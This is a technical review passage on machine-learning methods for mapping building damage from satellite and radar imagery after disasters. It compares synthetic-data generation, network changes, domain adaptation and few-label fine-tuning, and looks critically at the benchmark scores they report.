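A text-to-image model can alter a picture in ways that a filter cannot. Kalluri, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Disaster Assessment from Aerial Imagery Using Text-to-Image Synthetic Data*, used one to create the missing "after" images. Archives already hold pictures of most places before a disaster, and the type of disaster is soon known. The method has four steps:

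1. Take an old image of a building in the affected area and mask out its centre.
2. Have the text-to-image model MUSE fill the gap to fit a prompt, such as one for an aerial view of a house damaged by a tornado. Prompts for intact buildings supply the other class.
3. Make four versions, keep the one that best fits the prompt according to a separate image–text model, and take the label from the prompt.
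4. Train a damage network on real images of past disasters, then retrain only its last layers on the synthetic pairs.

The last step limits how far the network can adjust to the quirks of generated images. Retraining the whole network on these images gave slightly worse results.

Kalluri and colleagues measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision and recall across all thresholds. A perfect model scores 100, and random guessing scores the percentage of buildings that are damaged, which was below 20 in their data overall. For each xBD event in the table, the real training images came from the other two events.

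| New disaster | Real images only | With synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Moore tornado | 19.0 | 78.7 |
| Nepal flooding | 27.2 | 52.4 |
| Portugal wildfires | 29.7 | 32.1 |
| Four US hurricanes, each held out in turn (average) | 39.8 | 45.1 |

The average score for the three xBD events more than doubled, from 25.3 to 54.4, but most of the gain came from the Moore tornado, which had a weak baseline. A network trained only on the Portuguese wildfires scored 45.3 on Moore, and adding the Nepalese floods to its training data lowered that to 19.0. If 45.3 is used as the baseline, the gain from the synthetic images is 31 points (to 76.0) instead of 60. The method barely helped in Portugal, possibly in part because three of the four damage prompts for that event describe burnt forest, not burnt buildings.

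A more serious problem is that Kalluri and colleagues used validation images from the new disaster to decide when to stop training, a step they call "very crucial" to good performance. An emergency team would not have these images. The scores therefore measure how well the method performs when training stops at the right time, and nobody knows how much of the gain would remain otherwise.

A later paper, *Effective Damage Data Generation by Fusing Imagery with Human Knowledge* (2025), proposes using vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, to generate extra damage examples. Real examples are scarce, since the three damage levels together cover about 1.5% of the pixels in xView2's training images. But a network trained on generated examples can learn to recognise traces left by the generator, as Guo and colleagues found with their composites, so networks trained with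 any new generator need to be tested on real, unseen damage.

### Changes to the network

Guo and colleagues' two-expert plug-in leaves the existing damage network unchanged. *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains* (Gençoğlu and Ekenel, 2026) instead makes three changes to MambaBDA, the damage-mapping version of ChangeMamba. One part of MambaBDA finds buildings in the before image, and another compares it with the after image to grade damage.

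Focal loss makes training concentrate on pixels that the network finds hard. For a pixel whose correct class gets probability *p*, the loss is

−α (1 − *p*)^γ log *p*,

where α is a weight for that class and they set γ to 1.5. If *p* is 0.9, the factor (1 − *p*)^γ shrinks the usual loss to 3% of its size. If *p* is 0.3, it leaves 59%. Easy intact buildings therefore stop dominating the average. Focal loss alone made training unstable, so Gençoğlu and Ekenel mixed it with the original losses.

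Attention gates weaken features from irrelevant surroundings such as roads, shadows and water. Each gate computes a number *a* between 0 and 1 and multiplies the feature by 0.5 + 0.5*a*, so it can at most halve the feature. Gates usually helped in the part of the network that finds buildings, but they were unreliable in the part that grades damage, where they sometimes steered the network towards the wrong areas.

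The alignment module estimates a horizontal and a vertical shift at every point and moves the before image's features to match the after image. Together, the three changes add less than 1% to the network's 88 million parameters.

On familiar disasters, the best combinations raised the overall xView2 score by 0.8 to 5 points out of 100. The often-quoted gain of 27 points on unseen disasters comes from one test, in which a network trained on xBD mapped the 2022 floods in Pakistan. The table shows overall scores for networks trained on xBD. All the gates in the table are in the part of the network that finds buildings.

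| Version | xBD (familiar) | Pakistan floods | Hurricane Ida | Türkiye earthquakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MambaBDA | 78.1 | 29.6 | 40.7 | 25.2 |
| Focal loss + gates | 78.8 | 56.6 | 39.3 | 27.1 |
| Alignment + gates | 79.1 | 47.9 | 46.5 | 26.5 |
| All three | 79.2 | 37.1 | 43.1 | 25.2 |

A team that could test only on xBD would have picked the version with all three changes, which gained 7.5 points in Pakistan, 2.4 on Ida and nothing in Türkiye. The version that produced the 27-point gain did worse than the original on Ida. Gençoğlu and Ekenel tested nine modified versions, so the best result for each disaster is partly due to chance.

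The scoring formula also magnifies the Pakistan result. F1 for minor damage rose from 0.05 to 0.54, while F1 for destroyed buildings slipped from 0.41 to 0.40. The formula uses a harmonic mean, which the near-zero F1 for minor damage had held down. Replacing only that value in the original network's results would raise its overall score from 29.6 to about 54, nearly the entire gain. The improvement is useful for estimating how many houses need repairs, but not for finding collapsed ones.

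In Türkiye, nearly all of the overall score came from locating buildings, and the original network's damage score was 0.02 out of 100. Adding focal loss and gates raised the overall score by 1.9 points, but F1 for destroyed buildings fell from 0.18 to 0.09, so a rescue team would have been better off with the original network despite its lower overall score.

### Supplying the type of disaster

A response team knows at once whether it is dealing with a flood or a fire. The type of disaster affects both what damage looks like and what share of buildings to expect at each damage level. In the BRIGHT Challenge's final test, 65% of buildings in the Californian wildfire scenes were destroyed, whereas 55% of those in the Jamaican hurricane scenes were damaged but standing.

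DisasterAdaptiveNet, one of the networks in the xBD-S12 tests, takes the disaster type as an extra input. A small added layer replaces each internal feature with

*a* × feature + *b*,

where *a* and *b* depend on the disaster type. The network can then give standing water more weight after a flood than after a tornado. Dietrich and colleagues found that this brought no improvement over the same kind of network without it. They suggest that the disaster type mainly helps to separate minor from major damage, whose definitions vary with the hazard, and they had merged those levels. Their Sentinel images may also have been too coarse to benefit, so the result does not rule out a gain on sharper images with all four levels.

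*Keep Your Friends Close, and the Right Neighbours Closer* (2026) sets up a fairer trial of the idea. It keeps all four damage levels, uses sharp images, leaves out one xBD event at a time, and gives the network that event's disaster type. The same design can be tried on Hurricane Ida, which is not in xBD.

The winners of the BRIGHT Challenge adjusted their confidence thresholds by disaster type. When their software classified a scene as a wildfire, it required less confidence to label a building destroyed and more to label it damaged. Theirs was the only ranked entry to score above 0.1 on the wildfire. However, they also retrained on the unlabelled test images, and Chen and colleagues give no separate score for the thresholds.

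Giving a model the disaster type helps only if its training data includes past events of that type. A network trained without examples of landslides cannot have learned how to use the label "landslide". Gerard and colleagues kept at least one event of each type in both parts of their xBD split, reasoning that it makes little sense to test a model on wildfires if it was not trained on any.

### Radar through cloud and darkness

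Radar satellites can work at night and through cloud or smoke because they send out their own microwaves and record the echoes. After the August 2023 wildfire on Maui, smoke hid much of the ground in an optical image, while a radar image showed the burnt area clearly.

*BRIGHT* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) introduced the dataset behind the BRIGHT Challenge. The dataset covers 14 disasters and about 385,000 buildings. Its "before" images are optical because sharp radar images from before a disaster are scarce, and because optical images show clearly where the buildings were.

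They measured how much accuracy is lost by using radar instead of optical images on five of the disasters that also had good optical images from afterwards. They scored accuracy by mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the area where prediction and label agree on a class, divided by the area that either covers, averaged over the classes. A network called DamageFormer scored 65.6% using radar, 69.8% using optical images and 70.8% using both. The loss of about four points with radar is small when cloud would block the optical view.

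The averages combine very different results for different hazards. For destroyed buildings, the overlap exceeded 70% after wildfires and volcanic eruptions. For buildings that were damaged but standing, it was below 20% after wildfires and about 5% after eruptions. Earthquake damage was hard to identify at both levels because it is varied and often too subtle to change the echo much.

Models can also learn shortcuts from radar images. Chen, Song and colleagues examined which parts of an image drove the predictions for the eruption at Goma, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and found strong responses across the lava field. Lava is an excellent sign of destroyed houses in Goma, but it would not help a model find them after an earthquake.

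The seven networks tested were less accurate on new disasters. With labelled examples from every event in training, their average scores across the 14 disasters were about 48% to 52%. With no labels from the event being mapped, the best network, ChangeMamba, scored 39.4%. Radar removes the shift caused by weather, but not the shifts caused by differences in buildings, hazards and the proportion of buildings damaged. It also introduces new shifts, because the echo from a wall depends on the direction and angle of the radar beam.

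In the BRIGHT Challenge, changes to network design recovered part of the lost performance. The winning team scored 0.054 on the unseen disasters when it fed the optical and radar images into one network as a single stack, and 0.110 when it processed them separately, located buildings first and combined the two later. Both scores are from before the team retrained on test images. The second-placed team saw the same pattern in its own validation data, scoring 0.120 with a stack and 0.264 with separate processing. It scored 0.002 with radar alone.

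Chen and colleagues point to two obstacles that the contest did not test or solve. The first is image alignment. Experts had aligned each optical image with its matching radar image by hand, but automatic alignment can still be off by several metres, about the width of a small house. The second is the lack of networks pretrained to recognise damage in radar images. Both winning teams started from networks pretrained on ordinary photographs, and every team had to train its models to recognise radar damage from BRIGHT's 14 disasters.

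### Satellite foundation models

Many satellite foundation models learn by filling in hidden parts of unlabelled images. Researchers hope that a model trained on images of most of the world's landscapes will make fewer errors on a new one.

Foundation models have so far given disappointing results on building damage. Rotich and Sarkar fine-tuned eight of them on xBD's labels, in a comparison reviewed by Cioppa and colleagues. The best scored 77.6 on the overall xView2 scale, against 81.8 for MambaBDA, which was pretrained on ordinary photographs. That test used familiar disasters, where broad pretraining helps least, but the scores of the two foundation models in the xBD-S12 tests also fell more than a plain U-Net's on unseen events. Cioppa and colleagues report that the variety of pretraining images mattered more than their number, and that larger models did not bring proportionate gains.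 Foundation models may be more useful as a fixed source of features for a small classifier trained on local labels.

### General vision-language models

A general vision-language model can grade a building from a written description of the damage levels, without any training on damage. Shakya, Hoier and Ahmed (2026), in *From Pixels to Semantics*, tried this with four open models: Gemma 3 (12 and 27 billion parameters) and Qwen3-VL (8 and 32 billion). They used image pairs from two xBD events, the Moore tornado (227 pairs) and Hurricane Matthew (238).

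The software first enlarged each image from 1,024 to 4,096 pixels across. A separate detector found the buildings, and the software cropped each one with a 30% margin. The vision-language model then received the crops from before and after the disaster, assigned one of the four damage levels, and wrote an explanation with safety advice for rescuers. Enlargement makes small buildings easier to process, but the added detail is only estimated, so a crack that isn't really there could change a building's damage level.

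The scoring makes it hard to tell how accurate the models were. One measure, CLIPScore, rates the overall match between a text and an image, so a fluent description of a damaged house can score well even if it gives the wrong damage level. For the other measure, four models graded the answers from 0 to 100, and three of them were also being tested. Neither measure compares the answers with the damage levels chosen by xBD's annotators, which are available for nearly every building. Counting the correct levels would have been more informative.

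The test events could also have been in the models' pretraining data. xBD has been public since 2019, both model families date from 2025, and their makers have not published full lists of the training images. A model could benefit even without having memorised xBD's labels, since news reports and aerial photographs of Moore in 2013 are widely available online. A high score on Moore would therefore not show that a model can handle an unfamiliar disaster. Testing the four models on images taken after their release, such as those of the Venezuelan earthquakes of June 2026, would avoid this problem.

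Most other tests of such models on satellite images have required captions or answers about a whole scene. Tehrani (2026), in *DisasterInsight*, notes that these tests provide little information about single buildings, and introduces a benchmark with questions about each building's use and damage. *Open-Vocabulary vs Supervised Learning Methods for Post-Disaster Visual Scene Understanding* (2026) lists clutter, reflections, smoke and large differences in object size as features that make the images hard for general models.

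Other researchers train the language model on the task or combine language with an ordinary damage network. *GeBDA* (2026) uses Google's open Gemma model to write out the location and damage level of every building as text, and describes its early results as promising. *Beyond Static Semantics* keeps a conventional network and gives it 20 written descriptions of damage, from three for intact buildings to seven for destroyed ones. Each level has several descriptions because a burnt house and a flooded one can both count as destroyed but look very different. The descriptions follow the Joint Damage Scale, so an agency that defines damage differently would have to rewrite them and check that the network's predictions change to match.

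## Trials of methods that adapt to the new disaster's images

Once satellite images of a new disaster arrive, a team can continue training its model on them, which is called domain adaptation. The methods that take the least work use only the images. Others need an analyst to mark some damaged buildings, or to grade a small sample at every damage level. Labeling every building is impractical. Gapp, Henry and colleagues, in *Efficient Fine-Tuning For Building Damage Assessment with High-Resolution Optical Satellite Imagery*, use an estimate from Valentijn and colleagues that one person can grade at most 100 buildings an hour. At that pace, one person would need 1,600 hours to grade the roughly 160,000 buildings damaged or destroyed in the 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye and Syria.

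### Unlabelled images: alignment, self-training and entropy

Feature alignment trains a network on labelled source images while making its internal features statistically similar on source and target images. When a team applies CORAL, one of the training objectives tried on past disasters, to a new one, it minimises

source loss + *c* × ‖*C*ₛ − *C*ₜ‖²,

where *C*ₛ and *C*ₜ are the covariance matrices of the features in the source and target, and the last factor adds up the squared differences between their entries. Only the source loss needs labels. Other versions train a second network to tell source features from target features, and adjust the first until the second can no longer do so.

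Chen and colleagues tried five standard adaptation methods with the network DeepLabV3+ in their paper on the BRIGHT dataset. The table gives mean intersection over union, averaged over 14 events.

| Method | Target labels | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | None | 35.6% |
| FDA (transfers the target's broad colour and brightness patterns) | None | 36.3% |
| AdaptSeg (alignment) | None | 36.1% |
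| CLAN (alignment) | None | 36.0% |
| AdvEnt (alignment) | None | 35.4% |
| PyCDA (self-training) | None | 33.2% |
| Ordinary training | A few | 38.8% |
| Best method using both labelled and unlabelled target images | A few | 40.0% |

A few labels helped several times as much as the best label-free method. CORAL raised macro F1 only from 0.27 to 0.28 in an earlier Hurricane Ida test that *Robust Building Damage Detection in Cross-Disaster Settings Using Domain Adaptation* (Mouradi and Kshirsagar, 2026) cites for comparison. These results fit the theoretical warning that alignment can match one event's intact buildings with another's damaged ones when the share of damaged buildings differs between events.

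Self-training uses the model's own confident predictions as labels, called pseudo-labels. If *ŷ*ᵢ is the most probable class for building *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gives it, training minimises

−(1/*m*) × sum of log *p*ᵢ,

over the *m* buildings for which *p*ᵢ is above a threshold such as 0.9. The team then makes new pseudo-labels with the retrained model and repeats the process.

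Suppose a town has 2,000 buildings, of which 100 are damaged. A model confidently flags 80 of the damaged buildings and 5% of the intact ones, which is 95. More than half of the buildings it pseudo-labels as damaged are therefore intact. Suppose also that all 95 have rusty roofs, and that the model was too uncertain to pseudo-label another 205 intact buildings with rusty roofs. Every building with a rusty roof in the retraining data is then labeled as damaged. If the retrained model flags all 300 intact buildings with rusty roofs, along with the same 80 damaged ones, its precision falls from 46% to 21%, and it is more confident than before. In a town of the same size with 800 damaged buildings, the same error rates would give 640 correct flags and 60 wrong ones, so 91% of the damage pseudo-labels would be right. Self-training is riskier where damage is rare, and a team without labels may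 not know whether damage is rare.

Test-time entropy minimisation skips the pseudo-labels and makes the model's predictions on the new images more decisive. If *p* is the probability of damage, the entropy of a prediction is

*H* = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*).

The entropy of a two-way prediction is 0.67 when the model gives one answer a probability of 0.6, and 0.20 when it gives that answer 0.95, so training to reduce entropy pushes each prediction further towards the answer the model already favours. The model could bring the entropy to zero by labelling every building intact with complete certainty. This is a serious weakness when most buildings are intact and the model already tends to label them that way.

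### DAVI: pseudo-labels from two models

One way to limit self-training's errors is to bring in a second model that makes different mistakes. Ahn, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable Disaster Damage Assessment via Change Detection with Vision Foundation Model*, do this with a method called DAVI. The second model is the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general network that outlines objects in pictures. DAVI works as follows:

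1. The source model gives every pixel a probability of damage, and the software marks pixels at 0.5 or above.
2. SAM, prompted with the word "Building", gives each pixel a confidence that it belongs to a building, once for the before image and once for the after image. The software subtracts the second from the first. A house that scores 0.9 before the disaster and 0.3 afterwards has a drop of 0.6. The software ignores increases, which suggest new construction.
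3. The software marks pixels whose drop exceeds a threshold. With no labels to set this threshold, it picks the value at which SAM's map agrees best with the source model's map.
4. It labels a pixel damaged if either map marks it.
5. It runs the adapting model on the images and on altered copies. Where both predictions are nearly identical and indicate damage, it adds those pixels to the source model's map.
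6. If the source model originally marked no damage anywhere in an image, the software erases all damage labels from that image to limit false alarms.
7. The adapting model trains on the resulting labels. Its loss is the usual cross-entropy plus 0.1 times the entropy of its predictions.

Ahn and colleagues trained the source model on two xBD events, the Woolsey fire in California and flooding in Nepal, and adapted it to three others. They merged the three damage levels into one and measured the F1 score for damaged pixels.

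| Method | Santa Rosa wildfire | Texas hurricane | Sulawesi tsunami |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Self-training on the source model's map | 0.73 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| TENT (entropy minimisation) | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| SHOT (self-training and entropy) | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| DAVI | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Oracle (with target labels) | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Self-training helped with the wildfire, where the source model had already been trained on another Californian fire, but not with the hurricane or the tsunami. Entropy minimisation with TENT lowered recall, as expected, from 51% to 19% on the wildfire.

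DAVI's advantage on the hurricane and tsunami is large, but the published breakdown of its components covers only the wildfire, where removing SAM and the refinements lowered F1 by just one point. It is therefore unclear which steps improved the other two maps. DAVI also still depends on the source model to set SAM's threshold and to identify which images contain any damage. After the tsunami, that model detected less than 3% of damaged pixels. If it detects no damage in an image of a flattened street, step 6 discards whatever SAM found there.

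Ahn and colleagues also mapped the 2023 earthquake in Türkiye from 1,648 image pairs and labelled a random 10% of the pairs by hand to check the result. DAVI's F1 was 0.68, compared with 0.42 for SHOT and 0.36 for plain self-training. These scores are stronger evidence than the xBD scores because the earthquake is not in the benchmark.

The BRIGHT Challenge winners used the type of disaster to check their pseudo-labels. They discarded those that did not fit the damage pattern expected for that type, such as mostly destroyed buildings after a wildfire, and retrained the network on the rest. This step, combined with the fusion of three models, raised their score on the unseen disasters from 0.110 to 0.182, but the published results do not separate the two effects. The second-placed team scored 0.181, and its description includes no retraining on test images. Chen and colleagues, who organised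 the contest, warn of confirmation bias in this kind of self-training.

### A few damaged buildings

Soon after a disaster, an analyst can usually identify some clearly damaged buildings, but confirming that others are intact takes longer. Neither DAVI nor ordinary self-training uses these damaged examples. Wang and colleagues introduce PANDA, which needs labels for only some of the damaged buildings. All other buildings, both intact and damaged, stay unlabelled.

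PANDA starts with a network trained on crops of buildings from images taken after past disasters. It freezes the final layer, which turns features into a damage prediction, and adapts only the layers that produce the features. A team therefore needs the trained model but not the old images, which may be slow to transfer or restricted by licence.

The first part pulls together the features of buildings that the frozen layer puts in the same class. Some of those pairs will be wrong. For two buildings whose features have similarity *s*, from −1 to 1, the loss is

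2 × √(1 − *s*).

Its gradient is larger for pairs that are already similar. The gradient for a pair with a similarity of 0.8 is about 1.9 times that for a pair at −0.5, so an intact house wrongly paired with a ruin has less influence.

The second part decides which unlabelled buildings to trust:

1. The software keeps an average feature vector, or prototype, for damaged buildings and another for intact ones.
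2. In each round, every unlabelled building gets a vote for the class with the nearer prototype. A running score combines the votes, with a weight of 0.9 on the old score and 0.1 on the new vote. It starts at 0.5, and ten successive votes for damage bring it to 0.83, so a single bad prediction has little effect.
3. A second classifier, the verifier, trains on the labelled damaged buildings and these running scores. If it is confident that an unlabelled building is intact, the software uses "intact" as that building's training label in the current round but leaves the running score alone. This allows later rounds to correct an early mistake.
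4. The main network trains on the labelled damaged buildings and on those unlabelled buildings about which the verifier is confident. It skips the rest.

For the main test, Wang and colleagues trained models on 14 xBD events and adapted them to three others, using 400 labelled damaged buildings from each. The table gives F1 scores for damaged buildings, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Labels from the new event | Joplin tornado | Lower Puna eruption | Santa Rosa wildfire |
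|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | None | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| TPDS | None | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| DCPL | None | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| ImbPU (no training on past damage) | 400 damaged | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| PANDA | 400 damaged | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

DCPL, which refines pseudo-labels without any target labels, came within 4 points of PANDA on the tornado and 6 on the wildfire. PLUE, another label-free method, was slightly more accurate than PANDA on the wildfire (96.5% against 96.2%). The main benefit of the labels was more consistent results across disasters. TPDS was the best label-free method on the eruption but did worse than no adaptation on the wildfire, and a team without labels could not have known which result it would get.

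These scores also come from tests with good building outlines. With outlines extracted by another network, PANDA's F1 barely changed for the tornado and wildfire but fell from 0.83 to 0.61 for the eruption.

Conditions in the trial on the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 were closer to those of an emergency. PANDA received 50 buildings labelled as damaged and 2,000 unlabelled buildings from each fire. Wang and colleagues then scored it on all 26,280 buildings in the Eaton area, 14% of which were damaged, and all 7,799 in the Palisades area, where 65% were damaged. The last row below is calculated from those shares.

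| Method | Labels from the new event | Eaton F1 | Palisades F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | None | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Unlabelled buildings treated as intact | 50 damaged | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| DCPL | None | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Ordinary supervised training | 25 damaged, 25 intact | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary supervised training | 50 damaged, 50 intact | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| PANDA | 50 damaged | 0.93 | 0.83 |
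| Every building called damaged | None | 0.25 | 0.79 |

Treating unlabelled buildings as intact fails badly because so many are damaged, probably about 1,300 of the 2,000 in the Palisades sample. PANDA's result on Eaton is impressive, but on Palisades it scored only 4 points higher than calling every building damaged. It beat ordinary training with 100 labels by only 2 points, which is less than the variation between runs. With 400 damaged examples, its Palisades score rose to 0.92.

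Experts produced the reference labels for both fires by reviewing and correcting maps from Microsoft's AI for Good lab. Any mistakes they missed would lower PANDA's score where PANDA was right and raise it where PANDA made the same mistake.

### A small set with every damage level

A team that also has labels for intact buildings can use ordinary supervised training on the new event, which is called fine-tuning. Mouradi and Kshirsagar fine-tuned the winning xView2 entry, an ensemble of 12 networks, for Hurricane Ida with a dataset of 87 satellite image pairs from Louisiana. They used 80% of the pairs for training, 10% for choosing between models and 10% for testing.

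Without fine-tuning, the ensemble had a macro F1 of 0.17 and detected essentially no destroyed buildings. The best fine-tuned version scored 0.56, but its images were processed differently. When the processing was the same, with outlines and extra contrast blended into the images, fine-tuning raised the score from 0.17 to 0.52. The 0.17 baseline may still be unfairly low, because the original networks had not been trained on images altered in this way.

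The test set has only about nine image pairs, from the same storm and area as the training set. Across the fine-tuned versions, F1 for destroyed buildings ranged from 0.00 to 0.52 depending on how the researchers sharpened or recoloured the images. Fine-tuning clearly helped, but this variation makes the size of the gain for destroyed buildings uncertain. The best version scored only 0.004 higher than one that used unprocessed images, a difference too small to be meaningful.

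Gapp and colleagues tested how few labels are enough to adapt a model to a new disaster. They graded 5,075 buildings for damage in six war-damaged Ukrainian cities and started from a ChangeMamba model they had trained on xBD and 12,500 computer-generated image pairs. The model's overall xView2 score was 0.79 on xBD disasters represented in its training data and between 0.30 and 0.48 on the Ukrainian cities.

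They fine-tuned it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a layer's original weights *W*₀ alone and adds a small correction:

*W* = *W*₀ + *s* × *AB*.

Here *s* is a fixed scale, and *A* and *B* are thin matrices. If *W*₀ is 1,000 by 1,000, it has a million weights. With a rank of 4, *A* and *B* together have only 8,000, so training takes less computing power and a small sample is less likely to distort the whole network.

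The main trial with few labelled buildings used half of a city for training and the other half for testing. The smallest training set had 12 buildings for each of the four damage levels, or 48 in all. Labelling them would take about 30 minutes at 100 buildings an hour, and training took about six minutes on one high-end graphics processor. The scores are the harmonic mean of F1 over the four levels.

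| City | No labels | 12 per level | 24 per level | All labels in the training half | F1 for destroyed, no labels → 12 per level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakhmut | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.58 → 0.50 |
| Mariupol | 0.13 | 0.49 | – | 0.60 | 0.62 → 0.64 |
| Rubizhne | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.69 → 0.69 |
| Sievierodonetsk | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.22 → 0.48 |

The other two cities had too few complete buildings at some damage levels even for the smallest budget.

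Mariupol's 36-point gain is partly due to the harmonic mean, which started low because the original F1 for major damage was 0.04. The plain average rose by 15 points, from 0.36 to 0.51. In three of the four cities, the 48 labels brought little or no improvement on destroyed buildings. They mostly helped the model separate the intermediate damage levels, which is more useful for planning repairs than for sending out search teams.

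Gapp and colleagues also fine-tuned on five cities and tested on the sixth, a method that needs no labels from the city being mapped. The harmonic F1 rose in every city, by 40 points in Sievierodonetsk but only 6 in Hostomel-Irpin, where the model made errors on small industrial buildings with metal roofs. This approach suits a long war, in which analysts can label one city before the next comes under attack, but not a sudden earthquake, when they have no time to label other cities first.

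### Labels from elsewhere in the same earthquake

*Smart Transfer* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) studied how to map damage in one town after an earthquake when analysts have already labelled buildings in other towns it hit. The study used 1,283 labelled buildings in nine areas of Türkiye hit by the February 2023 earthquake. Its system leaves DINOv3, a foundation model pretrained on satellite images, unchanged and trains a small network to turn DINOv3's features into a damage map.

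Two extra training terms are meant to help the small network transfer between towns. The first, pixel-wise clustering, groups the features of damaged pixels into 32 typical patterns and those of intact pixels into another 32, and trains the network to separate the two sets. The second, a distance-penalised triplet term, pushes apart the features of damaged and intact patches, most strongly when the patches are close together on the ground.

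Most of the accuracy came from the foundation model, DINOv3. When trained with labels from all nine areas, it had an F1 of 0.62, while the best conventional network scored 0.31. When each area was left out of training in turn, the version with pixel-wise clustering averaged an F1 of 0.64. Clustering raised the overlap measure by less than one point, from 68.5% for DINOv3 alone to 69.3%.

Fine-tuning on up to ten labelled examples from the missing area changed the overlap by at most about 0.3 points, whereas 48 buildings had made a large difference in Ukraine. Li and colleagues' model probably had less left to learn because it had already trained on the same earthquake, with similar buildings and images from the same satellites. They also adjusted only the foundation model in this test, and only briefly.

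Performance was much worse in a more realistic test, for which Li and colleagues labelled all 900 buildings in one part of Kahramanmaraş, a city they had left out of training. The best version had a precision of 91% but found only 30% of the damaged buildings. Its F1 was 0.46, compared with 0.67 on the selected image tiles from the same city. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are preliminary because they cover only one event, and describe the assumption that labels will be available for a new event as "mostly unrealistic".

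### Would the labels exist on the first day?

Published label budgets leave out some of the labels that researchers used to choose settings or models. The table lists both the published budgets and these additional labels. Its labelling times assume 100 buildings an hour.

| Trial | Labels for training | Labelling time | Other use of labels from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVI | None | None | None reported |
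| PANDA, xBD events | 400 damaged buildings | 4 hours | Compared settings on the tornado and eruption |
| PANDA, Los Angeles fires | 50 damaged buildings | 30 minutes | None reported; kept the xBD settings |
| Ukraine, smallest budget | 48 buildings | 30 minutes | Apparently chose the best of ten starting models on the city's training half |
| Hurricane Ida | All buildings in about 70 image pairs | Not reported | Used about nine pairs to choose models, and compared image processing on the test pairs |
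| Smart Transfer | About 860 to 1,240 buildings in the other eight areas | 9 to 12 hours | Chose the weights of the extra terms by scores on left-out areas |

The extra labels can matter because PANDA was unstable when one of its settings, which controls how slowly a copy of the network follows the original, was too low. The trial on the Los Angeles fires is more convincing than the one on xBD because Wang and colleagues carried the settings over unchanged.

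The labelling times are also minimums, because an analyst has to find the right buildings first. To collect 50 damaged buildings from a random sample of the Eaton area, an analyst would have to inspect about 350, which would take three and a half hours. Where 5% of buildings are damaged, finding 400 damaged ones would take 80 hours. Going straight to the worst-hit streets is faster but produces a sample of flattened houses, and Wang and colleagues caution that a model trained on a small set of damaged buildings may miss kinds of damage that the set doesn't include. The PANDA and Ukraine trials both took their small samples from finished labels that experts had reviewed, so neither tested labels made in a hurry.

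The times reported in these trials are also not counted from the start of the disaster. The satellite images of the Los Angeles fires date from 14 January 2025, a week after the fires broke out. For Ukraine, automatic alignment of the before and after images sometimes failed, and Gapp and colleagues had to match points by hand before the six minutes of training.

A team with half an hour for labelling could plausibly fine-tune a model on the day the images arrive. It should set aside some randomly chosen buildings to check the result, because adaptation can make a map worse, as TPDS did on the Santa Rosa wildfire. A few dozen buildings would be enough to reveal a failure that large only if a fair number of them were damaged.

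## Training a small model for each disaster

A team can train a small model on the new disaster alone instead of adapting one trained on past disasters. An analyst labels part of the new satellite scene, and the model learns from those labels and maps the rest. The roofs, light, camera and hazard are then much the same in training and in use, so most of the shift between events disappears. However, the model is of little use in the next disaster, and it can't produce a map until someone has labelled part of the scene.

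HASTE, the Microsoft platform that mapped the Venezuelan coast, trains a small model for each disaster. Robinson and colleagues describe two methods that need only an image taken after the disaster. Cioppa and colleagues argue that no definition of damage mapping should rely on a particular sensor or on an image from before the disaster, since that image may be missing.

### One network per scene

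HASTE's first method trains a U-Net to classify every pixel:

1. The analyst draws polygons around examples of background, intact buildings and damaged buildings.
2. The software turns the polygons into pixel labels and ignores all unlabelled pixels. It also labels a strip a few metres wide around buildings as background, so that the network learns where a building ends.
3. It divides the labelled areas into small tiles and discards those with too few labelled pixels.
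4. The U-Net trains on the remaining tiles and then classifies the whole scene. Part of it comes pretrained on ordinary photographs, but none of it on earlier disasters.
5. The analyst reviews the map, adds labels where it is wrong and trains again.

One round takes one to two hours. *Rapid building damage assessment workflow* (Robinson, Fobi Nsutezo and colleagues, 2023) describes using an earlier version after a tornado hit Rolling Fork, Mississippi, on 24 March 2023. A satellite photographed the town the next day, and on 26 March the team gave the American Red Cross damage estimates for 1,347 buildings. They had trained the network on 153 polygons: 34 of background, 71 of intact buildings and 48 of damaged ones.

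Outlining single buildings is slow, but an analyst can often see at a glance that a whole suburb is intact. HASTE lets the analyst mark such an area with one rough polygon, and training then minimises

average cross-entropy over the precisely labelled pixels + average *p*(damaged) over the pixels marked undamaged,

where *p*(damaged) is the probability of damage that the network gives a pixel. Suppose it gives 5% of the suburb's pixels a probability of 0.9 and the rest 0.02. The second term is then 0.064, and training can reduce it only by making the network less inclined to predict damage there. The term does not tell the network which of those pixels are buildings. Because it is an average, a huge polygon carries no more weight than a small one, so it cannot drown out the precise labels. But if the analyst has overlooked a collapsed house in the suburb, the penalty trains the network to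 overlook it too.

### The damaged fraction of one house

The software then computes the damaged fraction of each footprint, with margins of 0, 10 and 20 metres. Suppose a house measuring 10 by 10 metres has collapsed sideways, and the image has a resolution of half a metre per pixel. The network classifies 120 pixels inside the outline as damaged, and another 300 pixels of rubble lie in the yard, within 10 metres of the walls.

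| Margin | Damaged pixels | Valid pixels | Damaged fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 400 | 30% |
| 10 metres | 420 | about 3,260 | 13% |
| 20 metres | 420 | about 8,630 | 5% |

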